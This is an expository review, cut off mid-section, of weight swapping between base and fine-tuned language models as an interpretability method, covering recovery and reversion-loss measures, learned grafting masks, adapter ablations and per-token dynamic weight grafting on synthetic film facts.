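# Swapping weights between a model and its modified counterpart to find what carries a behaviour

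## What it means to swap weights between two checkpoints

Weight swapping is a way to find which parts of a neural network account for a difference in behaviour between two versions of it. A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a checkpoint is one saved set of them. Two checkpoints with the same architecture have the same layers, with the same number of weights in each. If they respond differently to the same input under the same settings, the cause must be the values of their weights. A researcher can copy some of those values from one checkpoint into the same positions in the other, run the resulting model, and measure how much of the behaviour transfers. Researchers also call this grafting, transplanting or patching weights. It is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour.

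Most experiments use a base model, which has learned to predict text from a large general collection, and a modified model, which has had further training, for instance to follow instructions. These paired models share an architecture and usually an origin, but differ in how strongly they show the behaviour being studied. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives up to billions of changes without showing which ones matter, and swapping weights between the models is a way to test this.

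### Weights, activations and the parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The values it computes from a text are its activations, which change with the input, while its weights stay the same.

Interpretability researchers mostly follow the description of the transformer architecture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a vector called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added. The vector may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer,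 a matrix converts it into a score for each possible next token.

A layer begins with attention, which moves information between positions. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with four weight matrices of its own in the standard design. The query matrix turns the stream at the current position into a query vector, and the key matrix turns the stream at each position up to that point into a key vector. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention that position gets. The value and output matrices then determine what the head carries over from there. Leaving out normalisation, a rescaling step before each part of the layer, the head adds this to the stream at position i:

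head output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ W_V W_O

Here xⱼ is the stream at position j, aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices. The query and key matrices affect the result only through aᵢⱼ.

After attention comes a feed-forward network, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which handles each position separately. Its units are neurons. A neuron has input weights and output weights, and the MLP adds up what all of them contribute:

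MLP(x) = Σᵤ g(x · inᵤ) · outᵤ

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the input weights as pattern detectors. The closer the stream x is to the pattern inᵤ, the more strongly the neuron responds, through a fixed nonlinear function g. The response sets how much of the vector outᵤ the neuron adds to the stream. Many recent models use a gated version with two sets of input weights per neuron. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swap a single neuron in such a model by moving both sets of input weights together with the output weights.

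Heads and neurons are natural units to swap because each one adds its own term to the residual stream. But the effect of swapping several together may not equal the sum of their separate effects, because each one's output depends on the stream it receives, which already contains the output of earlier layers. For example, swapping a head in layer 3 changes the input to every later layer.

### Fine-tuning and the weight difference

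Fine-tuning means taking a trained model and training it further, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. The weights start at their base values and move away from them step by step. The weight difference is where they end up minus where they began, entry by entry:

Δ = θ(modified) − θ(base)

where θ stands for the full list of weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call Δ a task vector. Adding all of it to the base model gives back the fine-tuned model exactly, so Δ contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including whatever has nothing to do with the behaviour under study.

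Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, instead freezes each original weight matrix and learns a correction to it that is the product of two thin matrices. If the original is d × k, the thin ones are d × r and r × k, with r much smaller than d or k. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues found that an r of one or two can be enough even where the full rank is 12,288. With r = 4 and corrections to only the query and value matrices, the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

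An adapter makes little difference to weight swapping in principle. Multiplying its two thin matrices gives a correction of the same shape as the original matrix, and adding the correction to that matrix produces an ordinary checkpoint. But the adapter limits what an experiment can find. If it changes only the query and value matrices, all other weights are the same in both checkpoints, so swapping MLP neurons will have no effect, whatever role those neurons play in the behaviour.

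### Why the positions correspond

Copying a weight "into the same position" makes sense only if that position plays the same role in both models. A shared architecture does not ensure this. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 in one layer of a model are exchanged, along with all their input and output weights. The sum over neurons has the same terms in a different order, so the model behaves exactly as before. If neuron 1 is then copied from the reordered model into the original, the original ends up with two copies of neuron 2 and none of neuron 1. It may well perform worse, even though the two models behaved identically before the copy.

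Transformers have many such symmetries. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) catalogue them. One can reorder the neurons or the attention heads within a layer. One can also rotate the whole residual stream, if every matrix that takes input from it or adds output to it is rotated to match. Inside a head, a change to the key matrix can cancel an invertible change to the query matrix. Nothing makes two models that start from different random weights settle on the same arrangement.

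Fine-tuning avoids the problem because it adjusts each weight in place without renumbering the parts. The best evidence that the correspondence survives long training comes from *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), in which Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether one model descends from another. They paired up the MLP neurons of two models by the similarity of their weights and checked whether the paired neurons tended to have the same index. Between Llama-2-7B and four of its descendants, they agreed so strongly that the p-value fell below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. One of the four, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion further tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. For four models with the same architecture but a separate origin, the same test gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.60, consistent with chance.

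Zhu and colleagues also trained two models of the OLMo 7B architecture on the same dataset, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The test found no correspondence between them at any point up to 18 billion tokens. So neither the architecture nor the training data lines up the positions, and the common starting point does. (A tiny p-value means that the order is far from random. It does not mean that every neuron has kept its old job.)

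Researchers can first align independently trained models by searching for reorderings and rotations that bring one into the coordinates of the other. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) did this for image classifiers by reordering neurons. Theus and colleagues extended it to small transformers, and Li and Shen report that after alignment they could blend the weights of two 160-million-parameter language models in any proportion with almost no loss in performance. A small loss remained for models with billions of parameters. Models that share an origin don't need this alignment.

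A mixture of two working models may not work, even if both started from the same weights. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) blended pairs of image models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights and generally found no drop in performance as the blend moved from one model to the other. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied text classifiers fine-tuned from the same BERT checkpoint and found a region of high loss between some pairs. The models on either side of it had learned different strategies, one relying on word overlap and the other more sensitive to syntax. Both experiments blended two fine-tuned models rather than putting part of a fine-tuned model into its own base, but they are still a good reason to check that a mixture can produce normal text before interpreting a low score.

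### The hybrid model

The checkpoint that supplies the weights is the donor, the one that receives them is the recipient, and the result is a hybrid model. Let S be the set of components to swap, where a component may be a whole layer, a weight matrix, a head or a single neuron. With the base as recipient, the hybrid takes its weights from the modified model wherever they belong to S and from the base everywhere else. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, also give the equivalent form

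θ(hybrid) = θ(base) + m ∘ Δ

where m is a list with a 1 for every weight in S and a 0 for every other, and ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. A swap, in other words, applies part of the weight difference at full strength and leaves out the rest.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports a small swapping experiment on two checkpoints of a 64-layer model trained by reinforcement learning to write code. The checkpoints differed in their number of timeouts. The weight changes between them were spread almost evenly over the layers, so the size of the changes did little to show which layers caused the difference. When weights were swapped, the first and last sixteen layers had almost no effect, layers 24 to 31 alone produced about half of the shift in timeouts, and layers 16 to 47 produced all or nearly all of it.

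Activation patching, a more common technique, replaces an activation with its value from another run, which also overwrites what earlier layers contributed to it. In a weight swap, the new component processes the input it receives from the recipient model. Steering shifts a model's activations or weights in a chosen direction. Model editing computes a new change to the weights, while a swap uses only values that training already produced.

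### Recovery and reversion loss

To say how much of a behaviour has moved, one needs a score B for the behaviour, such as the percentage of instructions that a model follows correctly. The recovery of S is the share of the gap between the two models that closes when the base receives S:

R(S) = [B(base with S from the modified model) − B(base)] / [B(modified) − B(base)]

If the base scores 20, the modified model 80 and the hybrid 50, the recovery is 30/60, or 50%. Swapping nothing gives 0% and swapping everything gives 100%. Other swaps usually fall in between, but recovery can be negative if the swap makes the base worse at the task, or exceed 100% if the hybrid outscores the modified model, as it slightly did in one case when layers 16 to 47 were swapped. Recovery is unreliable when the two models' scores are close. If they differ by only two points, an error of one point in the hybrid's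 score changes the recovery by 50 percentage points.

The experiment can also run in the opposite direction. Start from the modified model, set S back to its base weights, and see how much of the gap disappears. This is the reversion loss:

L(S) = [B(modified) − B(modified with S set back to base)] / [B(modified) − B(base)]

The two measures have an exact connection. Take the modified model and set S back to base. The result has base weights in S and modified weights everywhere else. But that is also what comes out of starting with the base and swapping in everything except S. The two procedures build the same hybrid, so it has the same score, and substituting one description for the other gives

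L(S) = [B(modified) − B(base with everything except S)] / [B(modified) − B(base)]

L(S) = 1 − R(everything except S)

"Everything" here means every weight, including the token embeddings and normalisation weights, which fine-tuning may have changed along with the heads and neurons. If an experiment leaves the embeddings and normalisation weights out of both S and its complement, the identity no longer holds exactly.

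Recovery tests sufficiency, or whether the modified weights in S are enough to produce the behaviour in a model that is otherwise the base. Reversion loss tests necessity, or whether the modified model needs those weights to produce the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the corresponding tests on activations are "usually not complements of each other", and that neither result implies the other. The same is true of weights. The identity relates the reversion loss of S to the recovery of the other components, and by itself gives no information about the recovery of S.

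### Two components in series

A toy model shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose a behaviour depends on two components, and the second amplifies the output of the first, so the score is a × b. In the base model a = b = 1, and in the modified model a = b = 3. Taking each component from either model gives four possible combinations.

| Weights of a | Weights of b | Score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
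| base | base | 1 | 0% |
| modified | base | 3 | 25% |
| base | modified | 3 | 25% |
| modified | modified | 9 | 100% |

The gap is 8 points. Swapping a into the base raises the score from 1 to 3, a recovery of 2/8, or 25%. Setting a back to base in the modified model lowers the score from 9 to 3, a reversion loss of 6/8, or 75%. By symmetry, b has the same recovery and reversion loss. The identity holds because b is everything except a, so a's reversion loss equals 1 minus b's recovery, or 1 − 25% = 75%.

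The single recoveries add up to 50%, although the two components together account for all of the behaviour. Writing each modified value as 1 + 2 shows where the rest went:

(1 + 2) × (1 + 2) = 1 + 2 + 2 + 4

The 1 is the base score, each 2 is what one component adds alone, and the 4 is the interaction, which appears only when both have changed and makes up 4/8, or 50%, of the gap. A single swap into the base can't show the interaction, but reverting either component removes it, so the reversion losses count it twice and add up to 150%. Even with correct measurements, a researcher who had run only swaps would conclude that component a was a minor contributor, while one who had run only reversions would conclude that it carried most of the behaviour.

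Redundant components show the opposite pattern. Let the score be the larger of a and b, with the same values as before. Either swap alone raises the base model's score from 1 to 3, the modified model's full score, so each component has a recovery of 100%. Reverting either one alone leaves the score at 3, because the other still supplies that value. The interaction is −100%, and a search by reversion would miss both components. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with AND and OR gates, and note that real transformers contain both arrangements. Some heads depend on the output of earlier heads, and some "backup" heads take over part of a task when the head that normally does it is disabled.

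Single-component scores therefore can't simply be added together. Ten components with recoveries of 4% each might recover 90% when swapped together, or 10%, and finding out requires building that hybrid. Building every hybrid is impossible in practice, because a 64-layer model allows 2⁶⁴ combinations (about 18 billion billion) even when the components are whole layers. Single swaps and single reversions together cover 128 of them.

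## Fine-tuned skills: which small part of the weight change is enough

A researcher can use an optimiser to search for a set of weights that is enough to carry a behaviour, rather than building hybrids one at a time. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach, which they called model grafting, in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They found that copying about 0.01% of a fine-tuned model's weights into its base gave over 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. The result is now dated, since the models had roughly a hundred million weights and did little more than classify sentences. Later researchers have extended the idea to grafting one token at a time and to masks for reasoning ability.

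### Learning which weights to graft

Most of the experiments used RoBERTa-base, a text encoder from 2019. Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on 13 tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They phrased each task as a prompt, so the base model could attempt it before any fine-tuning. In the main setting, they fine-tuned the model on 4,096 examples of each class.

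Their hybrid is again θ(base) + m ∘ Δ, and they call the list m of ones and zeros a mask. The goal is a mask with very few 1s whose hybrid has a low loss on the task. There are far too many masks to try, and gradient descent can't adjust an entry that has to be exactly 0 or 1. So the search uses values in between:

m = m₀ ∘ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − m₀) ∘ σ(S)

Here m₀ is a starting mask, S holds one adjustable number per weight, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The mask keeps its starting entry where σ(S) is near 0 and flips it where σ(S) is near 1. The starting mask selected the 0.001% of weights that had changed most during fine-tuning. Panigrahi and colleagues started with σ(S) close to 0 and took 100 gradient steps on S, without changing either checkpoint.

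By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to a mask entry is the slope with respect to that weight, multiplied by the weight's change Δ. A weight is therefore a good candidate if its change is fairly large and also lowers the loss. Masks chosen by size of change alone did much worse than learned masks with the same small number of weights.

The final masks contained at most 8,500 weights. Average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.3% on six single-sentence tasks and from 84.3% to 80.9% on six two-sentence tasks. All twelve hybrids kept over 95% of the fine-tuned score. With only 64 training examples per class, three of the thirteen hybrids fell just short of 95%, at 93% to 94%. GPT-2 small, a text generator of similar size, needed 0.05% of its weights.

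"95% of the fine-tuned accuracy" is a more generous measure than recovery, because it counts what the base model could already do. Panigrahi and colleagues also grafted random sets of weights of the same size. These grafts should barely change the base model, so their scores can be used to approximate the base model's. The table gives scores in percent (F1 for QQP, accuracy for the rest) with 0.01% of the weights swapped. The FISH mask comes from an earlier method that picks weights by how sensitive the base model's predictions are to them.

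| Task | Fully fine-tuned | Learned mask | FISH mask | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.3 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 |
| AG News (topic) | 92.7 | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 88.0 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 79.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 |

On this basis, the learned masks, which select only one weight in ten thousand, recover about 101% on SST-2, 94% on AG News, 91% on QNLI and 88% on QQP.

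However, the result depends on how the model was trained. These models were trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). When Panigrahi and colleagues used AdamW, a far more common optimiser for language models, they found no small mask that worked well for models fine-tuned on a single task. This is likely because AdamW rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so even weights with little influence on the loss change a lot. When they added a penalty on the total change in the weights, they found small masks again. Models trained with AdamW on eight tasks at once had small task-specific masks even without the penalty.

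### What a learned mask can show

A successful graft shows that the chosen weights are sufficient, but other sets might do as well.

Searching for a mask may also create some of the skill it is supposed to locate. Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, took a pre-trained BERT model and trained only a mask that chose which weights in its main network to set to zero, leaving the rest unchanged, along with a small output layer for each task. Masks that zeroed anywhere from 1% to 40% of the weights performed nearly as well as ordinary fine-tuning on standard language tasks. Training the output layer alone failed, so the result depended on the masks. Choosing a mask is therefore a form of training, even when there is no fine-tuned model to take weights from. Panigrahi and colleagues' masks could add skill in the same way, because specifying 8,500 positions out of 85 million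 takes about 125,000 bits, and the search uses the task to set them.

The FISH masks are the best evidence that at least some of the skill was already in the weight difference, rather than created by the search for a mask. The method chooses weights using the base model, so it can't tune the choice to the hybrid's performance. On SST-2, its mask still has a recovery of about 90%. On QNLI, recovery is only 39% and varies widely between runs, but a 0.1% FISH mask still raises accuracy from 65.1% to 81.3%.

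The same comparison shows that the subset need not be unique. On SST-2, only 9% of the weights in either the learned mask or the FISH mask are in both, yet both hybrids score above 90%. The evidence therefore supports the claim that these 8,500 weights are enough for the skill, but not the stronger claim that the skill is in them.

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, found many sufficient subsets in a different kind of experiment. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on maths and sorting problems, but let only a random 1% of the weights change. They drew 20 random subsets, and nearly all matched or beat full training, although any two had almost no weights in common. Performance collapsed only when they trained about 0.01% of the weights or fewer. In this kind of training, the chosen weights can adjust to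 make up for the frozen ones (and the learning rate was 100 times higher), whereas weights swapped after training can't adjust. A random 1% may therefore be enough to learn a skill in and still be useless as a graft. In Panigrahi and colleagues' experiments, grafting a random 1% of the fine-tuned weights gave SST-2 accuracy about one point higher than grafting a random 0.01%, and gave no improvement on QNLI.

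To test whether different skills use different weights, Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one model on eight tasks together and learned a mask for each. The masks overlapped little, though somewhat more for similar tasks. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024), which controls mask size with an explicit penalty, reports overlaps mostly below 5% between tasks when each mask covers 1% of the weights. Low overlap alone is weak evidence that skills use different weights, because two methods can choose nearly separate weights for the *same* task. Performance is a better test, and grafting one task's weights helped that task and a few related ones, such as another sentiment dataset, but had little effect on the rest. The transfer could also be one-sided, as when the weights for MRPC, a paraphrase task, helped with QQP but those for QQP did not help with MRPC.

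A small part of the weight difference is not always enough, at least when it is chosen at random. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) studied blending ordinary chat models with versions trained to reason at length. Dropping a random half of the difference between the two models, and scaling up the other half to compensate, nearly destroyed the model's ability to produce language. Earlier fine-tuned models had survived the same treatment with 99% dropped. The paper concludes that the difference is inherently not sparse, but the test does not establish this, because a well-chosen subset might work where a random half fails. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the 0.01% figure applies to models with much heavier training.

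### What accuracy alone misses

A hybrid can match the fine-tuned model's accuracy and still behave differently. Panigrahi and colleagues' fine-tuned models were overconfident, and the hybrids were much less so. On QNLI, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 10.2 percentage points to 1.0. The hybrids could also do better on unfamiliar data. The QNLI model scored 62% on SNLI, a related task it had not trained on, while its hybrid scored 80%. The weight changes left out of the graft apparently included some that fit only the training data.

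Recent work on adapters shows the problem more clearly. Leaving out part of an adapter returns the weights it changed to their base values. In *From LoRA to Language*, Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) trained a low-rank adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to play ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on a shelf. They used recordings of expert play and added one pointless step, in which the player types "inventory" just before the winning move. The base model never does this and nothing in the game calls for it, so the adapter can only have learned it in training.

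They then kept only part of the adapter and played 60 games. The second score counts games in which the model both won and followed the rule, so it can't be higher than the first.

| Part of the adapter kept | Games won | Games won with the rule followed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 90% |
| MLP | 92% | 92% |
| Attention | 77% | 7% |
| Layers 0–8 | 48% | 0% |
| Layers 9–18 | 83% | 52% |
| Layers 19–27 | 50% | 48% |

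The attention part of the adapter alone won about 46 games but followed the rule in only four of them. Its recovery is 8% for the rule and, if the base model wins 13% of games here as it did on the 60 development games in another experiment in the same paper, about 83% for winning. Looking only at wins would therefore give the false impression that either half of the adapter carries most of what it learned.

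Because the two parts make up the whole adapter, the reversion losses follow from the identity in the previous section. Reverting the MLP part loses about 17% of the gain in wins and 92% of the gain in rule-following. Reverting the attention part loses nothing on either measure, and the apparent improvement from 90% to 92% is a difference of one game. The two parts are largely redundant for winning, as in the toy model where either component was enough. The MLP changes are sufficient for rule-following and, within this adapter, necessary.

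The layer results show the same thing. Layers 0 to 8 and layers 19 to 27 each win about half of the games, but the early layers never follow the rule, while the late layers follow it in nearly every game they win. The late layers' rule score is only 48% because they lose the other half of their games. Layers 9 to 18 score slightly higher, at 52%, but follow the rule in under two thirds of their wins. When one score depends on another like this, it helps to look at the ratio between them too.

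This result covers one rule in one adapter, tested on 60 games. Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues also repeated the test on an adapter trained without the rule. The full adapter won 77% of the games, while its MLP part alone won 97% and layers 9 to 18 alone won 93%, so some of what that adapter learned seems to have made it play worse. The researchers caution that differences of a few games are noise, but the difference between 77% and 97% is 12 games.

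### Reverting attention in a search model

In *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) looked more closely at attention in RankLLaMA-7B, a version of Llama-2-7B with an adapter trained to score how relevant a passage is to a search query. The adapter changes the attention matrices and the MLP in each of the 32 layers.

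Two kinds of test targeted single heads, single layers and windows of six consecutive layers. "Keep" tests reset all attention weights outside the chosen part to their base values. "Omit" tests reset only the attention weights inside it. Both leave the MLP changes in place.

For the layer and window tests, each model ranked 100 passages for each of 50 queries, with one relevant passage and 99 random ones. The measure was NDCG, which here is 1 if the relevant passage comes first, 0.63 if second, and less further down. The base model scored 0.199, about what a random order would get, and the fine-tuned model scored 0.911. Swapping a single head rarely changes the ranking, so the tests on heads and layers also measured how far the relevant passage's score was above the others.

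Both kinds of test pointed to the middle of the network. Keeping the attention changes in a window within layers 10 to 18 raised NDCG by over 0.4, more than half of the full gain of 0.712. Omitting the changes in layers 13 to 18 caused the largest drop. Among single layers, 14 and 29 stood out in both tests. Keeping the changes in some other regions also helped, but omitting them lowered NDCG only slightly, which again suggests redundancy.

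The "more than half" figure measures the combined effect of the window and the fine-tuned MLPs, because every keep model contains all of those MLPs and the base model it is compared with contains none. Keeping any single layer other than 14 or 29 gave roughly the same improvement, as one would expect if the MLPs supplied much of it. A fairer baseline would be a model with the fine-tuned MLPs and no attention changes. The omit tests don't have this problem, because they compare two models that differ only in the reverted attention weights.

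The results were similar for a version of RankLLaMA trained separately for whole documents. The important layers were roughly 7 to 16, and keeping the changes in those layers, again with all the MLP changes, recovered over 70% of the gain.

Perlman and colleagues also measured what the heads attend to. In the passage model, fine-tuning increased attention to rare words in layers 8 to 19, and attention from the passage to the query in layers 8 to 22. Across the 27 six-layer windows, the increase in attention to rare words had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the gain from keeping a window. But neighbouring windows share five of their six layers, so there are far fewer than 27 independent observations. Perlman and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation. The swaps show that attention changes in the middle layers matter for ranking, but not that attending to rare words is the reason.

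## New facts: swapping weights one token at a time

Every hybrid described so far applies the same weights to every token of its input. Later work such as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) does the same. It trains an update on a base checkpoint, in some tests to instil false facts, and then adds the update to the instruction-tuned checkpoint. Such a swap can show which layers carry a behaviour, but not at which point in a sentence they do so. Nief and colleagues (ICLR 2026) removed this restriction with a method they call dynamic weight grafting. They fine-tuned four language models on made-up facts about films, then chose between base and fine-tuned weights separately for each token. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token before the answer gave nearly the full fine-tuned accuracy.

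### The overwriting problem

Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model that Sarah Alexander and Annette O'Toole made a film together, and the model has to continue the sentence "Sarah Alexander starred in a movie with". It could reach the answer in two obvious ways. The layers may add information about O'Toole to the residual stream while they process Sarah Alexander's name, and attention then moves that information to the last token. Alternatively, the layers may add nothing about O'Toole there and produce the answer only at the last token, "with", from the name and the rest of the sentence. Nief and colleagues call the first mechanism enrichment and the second recall.

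Activation patching has trouble telling the two apart, because patching the residual stream at a token replaces the whole sum of what the layers have added there. Suppose a researcher copies the stream at "with" from a late layer of the fine-tuned model into the base model, and the base model then answers "Annette". The late layers at "with" may have recalled the name, or attention may have brought it over from an enriched "Sarah Alexander" several layers earlier. Patching an early layer doesn't solve this, since it can overwrite information that determines what attention retrieves. Patching the output of a single component leaves the rest of the sum alone, but that output still depends on everything computed before it in the run it was copied from.

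A weight swap avoids this because the hybrid computes its own residual stream. If a fine-tuned MLP at "with" produces O'Toole from a stream that only base weights have written to, the information must have come from that MLP.

### The algorithm

In an ordinary graft, the mask m has one entry for each weight or component. Here it has one for each component c and token position t:

θ_c(t) = θ_c(base) + m_c(t) · Δ_c

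The model then processes the sentence one token at a time:

1. Find the components with a 1 at the current token and load their fine-tuned weights.
2. Run the model on this token. Attention reads the keys and values already stored for earlier tokens.
3. Store the keys and values of this token.
4. Put the base weights back and go on to the next token.

Language models commonly store keys and values anyway, to avoid computing them again for each new token. Here the store also has a second purpose, which is to preserve the effect of the weights that were in use at each earlier token. The formula for an attention head from the start of the report becomes

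head output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ W_V(j) W_O(i)

The value matrix W_V now comes from the checkpoint used at position j, and the output matrix W_O from the one used at position i. The attention share aᵢⱼ also depends on both positions' weights, since the query is computed with the weights at i and the key with the weights at j. Swapping weights at the name therefore changes the keys and values available to later tokens, while swapping them at the last token changes its query and how the attention result is processed there.

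Every mixture could have failed, because fine-tuning might have changed the keys so much that the base model's queries no longer matched them.

### Films that don't exist

Nief and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers), Gemma 1.1 2B (18 layers), Pythia 2.8B (32 layers) and GPT2-XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters). The "base" Gemma was already instruction-tuned, so "base" here only means the model before it learned the films.

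They built three datasets of 1,000 synthetic film records each. The first paired real actors with invented films, the second invented both, and the third used real films and real actors but shuffled who appeared with whom. In one record from the first dataset, Sarah Alexander and Annette O'Toole star in *The Day*, a 2028 science fiction film set in Amberview. Each record filled five article-style templates and five shorter ones, several of them questions and answers, giving just under 10,000 training examples per dataset.

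The main test prompt was the "starred in a movie with" sentence. An answer counted as correct if the right token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. Nief and colleagues chose this top-5 accuracy because the prompt can continue in other ways, such as with "the" or a film title, and because a name can begin with different tokens ("R", "Rob", "Robert").

### Accuracy by position

In the position experiments, each token gets either all of the fine-tuned weights in the layers or none of them. Nief and colleagues tested all eight combinations of three parts of the sentence: the first actor's name, the last token and everything else.

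| First name | Other tokens | Last token | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| base | base | base | near zero |
| fine-tuned | base | base | 28% in GPT2-XL, the strongest case |
| base | fine-tuned | base | near zero in all four models |
| base | base | fine-tuned | 53% in Gemma, much weaker in GPT2-XL and Pythia |
| fine-tuned | fine-tuned | base | near zero, except in GPT2-XL |
| base | fine-tuned | fine-tuned | better than the last token alone, except in Gemma |
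| fine-tuned | base | fine-tuned | all or nearly all of the fine-tuned accuracy in all four models |
| fine-tuned | fine-tuned | fine-tuned | fine-tuned accuracy (100% in Gemma) |

The paper's strongest result is that fine-tuned weights at just the name and the last token recover nearly all of the fine-tuned behaviour, while using them everywhere else recovers almost none of it. Recovery and reversion loss for the pair are therefore both close to 100%. The pattern was similar in all three datasets, including the one that contradicted real cast lists.

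Nief and colleagues also conclude that either pathway can be sufficient alone. This is true for some sentences in some models, but the evidence is weaker for enrichment. In Gemma, Llama and Pythia, accuracy was near zero when every token except the last had fine-tuned weights. Those tokens included the name, so enrichment can't have done much in these models without a fine-tuned last token. The evidence that enrichment can be sufficient alone comes mainly from GPT2-XL, where enrichment alone still failed on 72% of the prompts.

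Recall has better support. Gemma reached 53% with base weights at every token but the last. Yet the last token's reversion loss in Gemma is nearly 100%, so the two measures differ much as they did in the toy model with two components in series. An enriched name is often unnecessary when the last token has the modified weights, but it isn't enough on its own.

GPT2-XL is the exception, because it kept much of its accuracy when only the last token had base weights. Nief and colleagues suggest that the tokens between the name and the last token can take information from the enriched name and pass it on, and that the model's 48 layers may leave more room for this, but they tested neither idea. These tokens also seem to help in Pythia. In both models, using fine-tuned weights on them as well as on the last token gave far better results than using fine-tuned weights on the last token alone. Two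 pathways are therefore not enough to describe these models, although the extra route is redundant once the name and the last token both have fine-tuned weights.

The four models differ in training data, attention, normalisation and position encoding, and any of these could explain their different results. Nief and colleagues suspect that newer models have more expressive attention, which would explain the stronger recall in Gemma and Llama. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) also points to architecture. It disabled attention or MLP outputs in several model families and found that Qwen-based models rely mostly on early attention layers to recall facts. But it only hypothesises about why, and it studied facts learned in pre-training.

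The last token in the main prompt is a preposition that belongs to the phrase "starred in a movie with", so the word itself might trigger recall wherever it stands. To test this, Nief and colleagues also asked "Who starred in a movie alongside Brad Pitt?" and began the answer with "An actor named". The last token still mattered most, which suggests that the effect depends on its position rather than on the preposition.

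The other variation added the film's title to the prompt. Using the fine-tuned weights at the title alone did not produce the right actor, but adding them there helped every model when the last token also had them. When only the first name also had them, adding them at the title helped GPT2-XL, made little difference in Llama and Pythia, and made Gemma worse. So adding more of the fine-tuned weights to a hybrid doesn't always bring it closer to the fine-tuned model.

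### What a top-5 hit means

Top-5 accuracy is a generous measure, as some published Gemma examples show. In one, only the last token had fine-tuned weights, and the correct answer began with "Uta". The hybrid gave "Uta" a probability of only 0.8%, against 90.1% for "John", but the answer counted as correct because "Uta" ranked fifth. In a Llama hybrid with base weights only at the name, "Lindsay" had a probability of 2.4%, three times as high, but ranked sixth, so the answer counted as wrong.

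A rare name like "Uta" is unlikely to rank fifth by chance, so the last token contributed something about the fact. But that hybrid would still nearly always give the wrong answer. When Nief and colleagues counted only the most likely token, they found the same pattern across positions, but the results for each pathway alone were weaker. The 53% and 28% are best read as the share of prompts where one pathway leaves a detectable trace of the fact.

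Low scores can also mislead, because a hybrid may fail when its parts fit together badly, even if the swapped weights contain the fact. Some hybrids gave most of their probability to common tokens such as "the" or punctuation marks. Nief and colleagues suspect that the mixture of features makes the model uncertain, so it predicts words that are frequent in any text. Poor fit probably doesn't explain the near-zero results, because the successful pair also switches back and forth between checkpoints, but it could well lower the scores of the single pathways. The hybrids also used the base model's final matrix, which converts the stream into token scores. Using the fine-tuned matrix left the overall pattern unchanged but raised the accuracy for the name alone, so part of what looks like weak enrichment may be a poor fit at the output.

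The strength of the fine-tuning also matters. The main models went through their training data ten times and showed signs of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with a learning rate ten times lower and 10,000 extra examples of ordinary web text and film reviews. The pair of positions still stood out, but each pathway alone was weaker. This suggests that heavy training on a narrow dataset makes the pathways more redundant.

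### A task model and a relation model

Using the fine-tuned weights at the last token could help in two ways, because training on thousands of sentences about film casts teaches the model both to answer with an actor's name and which actors are paired. Swapping weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model transfers both at once.

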